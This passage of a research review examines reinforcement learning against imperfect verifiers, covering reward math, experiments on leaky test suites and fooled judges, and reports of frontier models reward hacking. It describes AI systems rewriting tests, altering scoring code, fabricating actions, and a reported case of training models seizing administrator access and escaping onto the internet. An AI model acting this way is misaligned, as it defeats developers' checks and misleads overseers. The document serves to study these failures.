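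Each rejection is also evidence that the task is hard. One rejection raises the chance that it is hard from 42% to 83%. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. In the experiments, when a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computation.

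The same calculation applies to training. Suppose an accepted wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and a rejected answer does neither. The policy's average value before training is then $p - cq$, and training multiplies it by the common factor for accepted answers. With $p = 20\%$ and $q = 2\%$, the value is positive until $c$ reaches 10. On the hard prompt, it is negative once $c$ exceeds 0.05, and training then makes it more negative. A pass/fail reward can therefore lower gold reward when a wrong answer that passes is worse than one that fails.

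*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong falls as a model gets more answers right. A better model's mistakes are subtler, so a verifier can accept a larger fraction of them even while they make up a smaller fraction of all the answers it accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the model changes.

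### Scores with more than two values

The ratio stays fixed only because all accepted answers get the same reward. A learned reward model, a rubric or a program that gives credit for each test passed can score one answer higher than another. If a padded answer scores 0.9 and a better one 0.6, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the better one by $\exp(0.3/\beta)$. That is about 20-fold at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,800-fold at $\beta = 0.04$.

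An invented example shows the effect on gold reward. The reference policy's answers are 69% weak, 30% good and 1% padded, and the proxy scores them at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The first two scores are correct, but padded answers deserve only 0.2. The last column of the table uses the same proxy as a pass/fail reward, with 0.5 as the pass mark.

| $\beta$ | Proxy score | Gold reward, training on the score | Gold reward, training on pass/fail |
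|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Training on the score produces ordinary overoptimization, with gold reward peaking near $\beta = 0.2$ and then dropping below its starting value. Training on pass/fail produces a plateau, even though it uses the same underlying judgements, including the errors about padding. The pass mark removes the extra reward that the proxy gives padded answers over good ones.

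The protection depends on where the pass mark lies. At 0.8, only padded answers would pass, and gold reward would fall to 0.2. A pass mark also gives excellent and adequate answers the same reward, so training doesn't favor the excellent ones. Any extra reward breaks the tie among accepted answers, as DeepSeek-R1's reward for writing in the intended language did by design.

### What a ceiling on the reward prevents

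The theorem by Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed error describes a much worse failure of a graded score. Their proof constructs a policy that gets around the KL penalty. The policy raises the total probability of all responses that score above some very high $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each scores more than $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average reward. With $c = 10$ and $t$ equal to a million, one such response in 100,000 is enough to add about 10.

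The KL divergence from this change is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of how much more likely those responses have become. When the scores are heavy-tailed, extreme values are common enough that this logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The policy then behaves like the reference policy almost all the time and gets its reward from a few responses with extremely high scores.

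A verifier's reward cannot exceed 1, so this construction fails. To raise the average reward by 0.1, the policy must move at least a tenth of its probability from rejected answers to accepted ones. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

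A KL of 0.02 therefore allows a gain of at most 0.1. The same limit applies to a rubric score scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The process reward that gave 146 points for a page of empty steps had no such limit.

The ceiling only rules out large rewards at negligible drift. On the hard prompt, 95% of accepted answers are wrong even though the reward is bounded. The reassuring result of Kwa and colleagues for light-tailed error does not apply here, because it assumes that the error is independent of quality, and a verifier's false positives occur only on wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw overoptimization in reward models whose errors were probably light-tailed.

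They also warn that limiting the reward can itself distort it. A stock-trading agent's profits really are heavy-tailed, and if its reward stops at a fixed limit, the agent has no incentive to make very large gains larger or very large losses smaller beyond that limit.

### Random errors and persistent errors

So far the same wrong answer has passed every time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a verifier that errs at random, with a fixed chance of a wrong verdict each time it grades a response. They summarize its quality by Youden's index,

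$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of correct answers that it accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, a coin flip has $J = 0$, and a verifier with negative $J$ favours wrong answers.

For GRPO without a KL penalty, in the simplest version of their model, the share $u$ of wrong answers to a prompt changes over time as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(u)}\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

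Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(u)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers die out when $J$ is positive and take over when it is negative. Rad and colleagues call the change at $J = 0$ a phase transition. They write that when $J$ is positive, noise affects the "rate, not fate" of learning, meaning that it changes how fast wrong answers die out but not whether they do.

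Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the test verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems started at about 13%. After 1,410 steps, it was 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% at $J = 0.7$ and 13.4% at $J = 0$. At $J = -0.1$, it fell to 0.16%. These results fit the predicted directions. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

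False positives did more damage than false negatives. At $J = 0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when all were acceptances of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict that the verifier without false negatives does better. The equation above explains the result better. At 13% accuracy, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs produces a reward with a larger $\sigma$ than one that rejects 70% of correct programs, and predicted learning is less than half as fast.

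In this model accuracy approaches 100%, whereas with persistent errors it stops at $p/(p+q)$. The difference comes from the expected reward for each wrong answer. If errors are random, every correct answer receives an average reward of TPR and every wrong one receives FPR, so the exact solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If errors are persistent, some wrong answers receive the full reward every time.

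Youden's index, $J$, doesn't distinguish random errors from persistent ones, and on the hard prompt the difference is large. A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers and all correct ones has a $J$ of 0.98, close to perfect, in either case. At $\beta = 0.1$, this derivation gives a policy that is right about 95% of the time if the errors are random and 4.8% of the time if they are persistent.

Test suites mostly make persistent errors, because the same program is run against the same tests each time. Zhang (2026) points this out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and finds that the rewarded errors look like mistakes the model already made before training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that training recovers when an exploit that used to work every time works only half the time. The exact solution also predicts this recovery. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds of a correct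 answer over an exploit that works half the time by $e^{5}$, or about 150.

In the model of Rad and colleagues, adding a KL penalty keeps either correct or wrong answers from taking over completely and produces a stable mix of the two. The share of wrong answers settles below the reference policy's if $J$ is positive and above it if $J$ is negative. The penalty therefore prevents total collapse, but it cannot make a misleading verifier useful. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a related result for GRPO, in which the pass rate settles at a fixed value above the reference policy's.

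Equations of this type, called replicator equations, come from biology, where they describe how fitter variants spread through a population. They can predict real training runs fairly well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fitted the one free constant in such an equation to a single run, then predicted the reward gains of 318 runs from measurements of the starting model. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The same approach forecast whether training would amplify a given misbehaviour, based on how common it was at the start and how much the reward favoured it.

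### Where the idealized result breaks

The ratio of correct answers to false positives stays fixed only if there is some KL penalty, however small. When $\beta$ is zero, every policy that writes only accepted answers earns the maximum reward, including one that just repeats a single exploit. The algorithm and the starting point then determine which of these policies training finds. Lambert notes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that many recipes for reasoning models set $\beta$ to zero.

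In the model of Rad and colleagues, GRPO without a penalty eventually concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start. They do not study persistent false positives, but their equations can be applied to that case. Suppose that 20% of answers are correct, split among twenty approaches at 1% each, and that another 2% are false positives that all use one exploit. The exploit is then the most common accepted approach, so the policy would eventually concentrate on it. True success would rise at first and then fall towards zero, whereas it would settle at 91% if the ratio of correct answers to false positives stayed fixed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to collapse to the reward objective itself, and a KL penalty opposes that pressure without removing it.

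A small penalty may not be enough either, because a real model may be unable to represent the ideal mix. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens that pass if the first and last tokens match, as nine sequences do. His policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't check the third token against the first. The easiest way to pass is to repeat one token. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. Crude exploits are often easier to produce reliably than correct solutions, so this kind of collapse could favour them.

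The derivation also treats each prompt separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. A trick the policy learns on one prompt can become common on another where the reference policy almost never tried it. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, studies a toy model in which more diverse training favours strategies that work across many environments, even when they start out very rare. The strategy it considers is reasoning about how to get reward, but a general way of fooling test suites would have the same advantage, and so would general programming skill. Sharing parameters can therefore move the ratio in either direction.

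The ratio of correct answers to false positives can also change by chance. GRPO learns from a limited number of responses, and Rad and colleagues compare the resulting fluctuations to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. On the hard prompt, a group of 16 responses has a 28% chance of containing a false positive and a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer. The policy will probably be rewarded for the exploit several times before it is rewarded for a correct answer, and by then it may have stopped producing anything else. The ratio stays constant on average under the ideal solution, but a single run can lose the correct answers altogether.

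Finally, a verifier ignores most of what makes an answer good. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe what happens to the qualities it ignores with the Price equation, another import from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure some trait of a response, such as readability, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step changes the response's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

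$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Training makes traits more common if they tend to accompany rewarded answers and rarer if they tend to accompany rejected ones, even though the reward doesn't measure those traits. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small model on arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in the prompt, rewarding only correctness. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training and measured how strongly wrong suggestions swayed the model. The equation closely tracked the changes in that influence.

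Under the exact solution for a pass/fail reward, such a change can move the trait's average only as far as its average among the reference policy's accepted answers. If 60% of all the reference policy's programs have helpful comments but only 40% of the accepted ones do, the share can fall no lower than 40%. Stroebl and colleagues give a reason to expect such losses when a verifier accepts wrong programs. In their study, the false positives followed naming conventions less often and had worse comments than the correct programs.

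## What happens when models are trained against faulty tests and answer checkers?

If a verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time, theory predicts that accuracy stops rising below 100%, and a real training run can end up even lower. How much this matters depends on how many wrong answers the verifiers in use accept and whether a policy learns to produce them.

### How often the checks are wrong

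Many coding models train on bug reports from open-source projects. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the project's code) and earns the reward if the tests pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many such tasks reward a wrong patch. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, Rajan asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the developers' fix and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

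By this measure, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. One patch, for the web framework Django, set the required security variables only for the file names that appear in the test. The first version of the audit gave a figure of 28.6%. Rajan lowered it after finding that on three of the flagged tasks, the only patches that passed were the correct fix. Later papers still cite a range of 25% to 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks. The R2E-Gym count is now between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

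The rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, could hack 57.8% of the same tasks on average when Rajan showed it part of the correct fix, and 32.0% without that help. But a patch that behaves differently from the correct fix is not always wrong. If only differences on inputs that the bug report describes are counted, the rates fall to 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one.

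Models that are trying to solve the task earn reward for wrong patches much less often. Rajan examined 873 solutions used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The developers had kept each solution because it passed the tests. On an input described in the bug report, 19.4% of the solutions gave a different result from the correct fix. A language model reviewing the differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The share judged wrong was 5.4% in R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% in a newer dataset. No person checked these judgements. Most of the wrong fixes in the newer dataset were incomplete repairs, but one in the SWE-agent-LM-32B data checked for the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table written into the patch.

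Tests can also reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, another training set. Language models looked for test conditions that the task description did not justify, then wrote patches that followed the description but broke those conditions. This method flagged 1,091 tasks whose tests may reject a correct patch, and models from two companies agreed on 963 of them.

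Answer matchers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based matchers on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were right. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder dataset, because hand-written rules miss many equivalent forms. For example, they may not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The matchers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

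Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it. In one audit they describe, four configurations of common mathematics matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, although every answer was mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a matcher that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

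### Training on a leaky test suite

Zhang tested what such faults do to a model trained on them. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained two copies of the same model with GRPO on the same 250 problems, rewarding one copy for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang ran this comparison with five random seeds, using the same seed and otherwise identical settings for both copies each time. Each run lasted 400 steps with no KL penalty. The main model was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and Zhang repeated the experiment with models of 1.3 and 1 billion parameters from two other families.

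Zhang decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as benign. On 292 held-out problems scored with extra tests, the main model scored 0.20 points lower when trained on the original tests. The 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points.

The training reward was less reliable. The copy trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the other, without a matching gain on held-out problems. About 15% of its rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Some of these programs were correct but failed because the extra tests have their own faults, including invalid inputs and arbitrary conventions. Zhang used written rules to classify all 2,821 failing programs and found that 47.6% were truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In the other two families, the shares were 45.4% and 62.8%.

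False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference small enough to be chance. The exact solution for a pass/fail reward predicts that this share will not grow.

Zhang's interpretation is that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. Several observations support this:

- Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and measured how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. These rates predicted which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.
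- For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the untrained models' false positives gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.
- On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none.

The way GRPO rewards programs within a group helps explain the result. A correct program and a wrong program that was accepted earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either over the other. Training favors only wrong programs when every accepted program in the group is wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, and the share did not grow.

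Zhang also ran the two smaller models for 800 steps and again saw no growth. A fairly small increase could have shown up in the runs with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but even a four-point rise would probably not have shown up in those with the 1-billion-parameter model.

This is good evidence that ordinary gaps in a test suite can do little harm, but it comes from models that did not learn much. Training raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and by about 1.7 on the other held-out set, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. The problems were also short, and the case for verifiable rewards depends on training for far more than 400 or 800 steps. Zhang makes no claim about larger models.

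### A shortcut that works on every problem

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, got a different result with a task that has one general loophole. The model reads descriptions of several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and must write a logical rule that distinguishes the two groups. A correct answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

People can write the same rule in many ways, so the verifier checks whether the answer gives each train the right label, not whether it matches a reference. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name therefore passes, even though the prompt asks for the underlying pattern.

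Helff and colleagues detect this with what they call isomorphic perturbation testing. They rename every train and car in the problem, keeping colours and other properties the same, and then test the model's original answer on the renamed problem. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original problem but fails on the renamed one.

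They gave a range of models 1,000 problems at twenty levels of difficulty. The table shows the number of shortcuts among each model's answers.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 problems |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B and Olmo-3 7B | 0 |
| Eight models classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o | 0 |

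Most of the shortcuts occurred on the harder problems. Some answers contained the list, worded to look like a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has this car, or that one," and so on through the whole set.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. The table supports this only in part. Two Olmo models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts, and the paper only presumes which of OpenAI's models were trained with RLVR. Olmo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer than Olmo-3 32B, took a few shortcuts, as we would expect if continued optimization leads models to take them.

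Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps with identical settings except for the verifier. One verifier checked the labels on the original problem, and the other checked them after renaming. With the original verifier, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept rising while the reward from the renamed problems levelled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the verifier that used renaming, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

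This is overoptimization by the strict definition, with a program as the reward rather than a learned reward model. Improving the reward worked without any further restraint on the policy. The improvement took almost no effort, although someone first had to notice the loophole. The experiment has only one run of each kind, and all the problems concern trains.

This result probably differs from Zhang's because listing names earns the reward on every train problem, and each success makes the policy more likely to do it on all of them. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem is usually useless on the next, so the policy gains little by learning it. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and training recipes, so this explanation remains untested.

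### Errors that change each time

Much of the evidence that RLVR tolerates faulty verifiers comes from experiments with random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and corrupted the test results. In their main series of experiments, each time the model answered a problem, there was a fixed probability $p$ that every pass and fail in the group of responses would be reversed.

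The model's average score late in training was within 1 point of an uncorrupted run's for error rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. An earlier version of the paper gave 15% as the tolerable rate, the figure Zhang cites. The new figures are also uncertain, because the evaluation used only 90 problems and a few runs per setting. At a 20% error rate, the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

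Reversing a whole group has a simple effect on GRPO. If $A$ is the list of advantages, as the group-normalized rewards are called, then reversing the results turns $A$ into $-A$. On average the policy receives

$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

At $p = 0.3$, the average signal is $1-2p = 40\%$ of its full strength, but still points in the right direction. The factor $1-2p$ is Youden's index, $J$, which Rad and colleagues also used.

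Errors on individual responses lowered scores more than errors on whole groups. Reversing 10% of individual responses or test results lowered the best score by about 3 to 5 points, although most of these settings had only one or two runs. A single error can make a wrong program look like the best one in its group, whereas reversing the whole group keeps the relative spacing of its responses.

Tolerance also varies between models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's final math accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed.

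Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled errors do not model persistent blind spots, which are the usual kind in test suites.

### Using a language model to match answers

Developers often try to reduce false rejections with a model-based verifier, a language model that checks whether a response matches the reference answer. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid in which a rule-based matcher checks each answer first and a model rechecks the ones it rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a small general-purpose reasoning model as the second checker. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

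They then fine-tuned the second checker. On a fixed set of responses, it now recognized 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and was also right more often when it accepted an answer. But after about 450 iterations of training against it, the reward suddenly rose while an independent measure based on GPT-4o's judgements fell. The policy had learned to get answers accepted by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The policy's best accuracy before the collapse was 55.6%, hardly better than with the rules alone.

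A checker that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much harder to fool. When Huang and colleagues trained against a 3-billion-parameter checker of this kind, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's measure throughout. They suggest that a misleading answer can more easily influence the verdict when the checker writes out its reasoning.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with rule-based and model-based verifiers and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

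Plesner and colleagues also replaced their test suite with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy finished at 0.869 on the real tests, close to the 0.884 it reached when trained on them. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's score on the real tests peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, even as the verifier's reward kept rising. They did only one training run with each verifier, and the two verifiers differ in more than their error rates, so the results do not show how accurate a verifier has to be.

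Whether a policy finds an exploit can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs against a judge that differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the policy usually settled on the exploit within about 170 steps.

### Which errors do lasting damage

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* isolates the properties that make a verifier's errors harmful. The researchers trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both started at about 20% accuracy and reached 90% with a perfect verifier. They then built specific faults into the verifier and compared the reward it gave with the models' true accuracy.

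Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning, even when the errors were systematic. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which was almost every answer at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while the Olmo model learned to fool the language detector. A policy can still stall if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, because those questions then give it nothing to learn from.

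Accepting wrong answers caused more lasting problems. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right number, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, so the policy stopped learning once all the responses in a group earned the same reward. Accuracy levelled off below its usual final value but did not fall, because getting close to the right number takes some of the same skill as getting it exactly right.

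Other runs rewarded any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and usually went on to solve the problem correctly. Figures compiled by Gupta and Joshi show that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier in the same setting. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy had learned to write what looked like a Python program and then invent its output, so rewarding the word also reinforced a bad way of doing arithmetic.

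To separate the two cases, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* defines the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$, such as a word:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage response $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. Suppose one of four responses is correct. Its advantage is about 1.7, and the other three have about −0.6 each. A phrase that appears only in the correct response has a conditional advantage of about 1.7, and one that appears only in wrong responses has about −0.6.

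The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The outcome depended mainly on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the starting model used it:

| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare at the start | Phrase spreads along with correct answers, and accuracy levels off | Phrase becomes rarer and does little harm |

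The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how training would turn out. In one test, the researchers changed a verifier that accepted wrong answers on both sides of the right number so that it accepted only those above it, or only those below it. This made the verifier strictly more accurate, but the policy ended up worse because the remaining errors pushed it steadily in one direction. Mixing in a perfect verifier helped. Using it once every ten steps mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse caused by a harmful trigger required using it every second step.

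A model's behavior before training also affects whether it learns to cheat when it can alter the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in two Python files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle, replace it with an easier one, or rewrite the test so that it always passed. Of eight publicly available models, only two learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzle even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

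Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The cheating rate peaked between 80% and 90% in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B did not cheat even after this fine-tuning. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as in its examples, while a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat without examples changed the puzzle's target number.

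The wrong fixes that Rajan found in public training data also got there because developers had kept every solution that passed the tests. Most are ordinary mistakes on particular problems, like the errors in Zhang's experiment, and repeating them elsewhere would earn a policy little reward. The few that detect a test and return stored answers are a greater risk, because the same method could work on many tasks.

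A verifier's weaknesses can also stay harmless until a stronger policy exploits them. Huang and colleagues separately tested the general-purpose checker that had improved their training, and it accepted 23.6% of wrong answers that were little more than a stray symbol. The policy never exploited this during training, and they suspect it was not strong enough to do so.

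## Do frontier models exploit the checks they are trained on?

By 2025 the leading companies were training models strong enough to find weaknesses in the checks that smaller models miss. Outsiders can rarely observe this training, so most of the public evidence comes from tests of finished models on new tasks. The models receive no reward for high scores on these tasks, so testers infer that any cheating was learned in training. Developers' own reports add a smaller amount of direct evidence.

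### o3 and the cheating of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to use tools such as web search. In *OpenAI's o3*, an essay published that month in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert compares o3 with models from two earlier eras of overoptimization. When researchers used reinforcement learning to control simulated bodies, policies exploited flaws in the simulators. In one of Lambert's own experiments, a simulated cheetah that was supposed to run learned to cartwheel. In the RLHF era, the reward functions were flawed, and models trained for too long produced gibberish. In the RLVR era, he writes, overoptimization "makes our models super effective and even weirder".

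According to Lambert, o3 got better at completing tasks and worse at explaining itself. It put an invalid character into code, and the research lab Transluce found that it described actions it had never taken. Lambert guesses that training sometimes accepted a fake tool call as real, and that the policy would then quickly learn to repeat it. He expects such faults to be fixable because the software environment can confirm whether an action took place.

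Only part of this meets the strict definition of overoptimization. If task success keeps rising while explanations get worse, the reward measured success correctly but didn't measure the quality of explanations. Soubki and colleagues describe this kind of drift in traits the reward doesn't measure, and DeepSeek saw it when R1-Zero began to mix languages. The invented actions look more like reward hacking, but Lambert's account of how they arose is a guess.

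METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes less ambiguous cheating. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. It tested an early version of o3 on HCAST, a set of general software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The model hacked the reward in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. Its hacks included copying an answer that the scoring program had already computed and altering the program so that any answer passed.

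METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function there, though the tasks may also have been harder. The true rates of cheating may be higher, because when METR tried its two detection methods on another model's runs, each missed cheating that the other caught.

In older examples of reward hacking, such as a program that steered a simulated boat, the system had no representation of what its designers wanted, so it could not have deliberately ignored their intentions. o3, however, could describe what the user wanted. When METR showed it one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time. METR also added instructions to the prompt for one task and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack, with 20 runs for each row of the table.

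| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences between rows could be chance, but no instruction brought the rate close to zero. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with a bonus for high scores, and it knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did.

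### Evidence from inside training

o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. METR infers that it learned to cheat in training environments that resembled them, which is plausible but indirect.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects more direct evidence from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output to match. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs that it was tracking a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easy to hack and those that were hard to hack, and the difference grew over training.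 Suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered its training reward, so some of that reward depended on information about the grader. However, a model could also use such information to work out what a vague task required.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a much more serious case, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. For more than two months in 2026, models that OpenAI was training exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to use the system, and soon afterwards broke out onto the internet and attacked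 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently in search of answers to their tests. If those exploits raised the models' scores, as Rogero argues, training reinforced them.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published Anthropic's study of what else a model learns when it learns to hack, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the team trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Models that discovered reward hacks there went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. Rogero lists deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research among the results. Later RLHF removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not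 from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have missed what remained.

The effect is harder to see outside a large company. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced some of it in their own training environments. In a discussion of the post, one of the researchers agreed that misalignment was too rare, and the error bars too wide, to conclude much about one of the remedies they tested.

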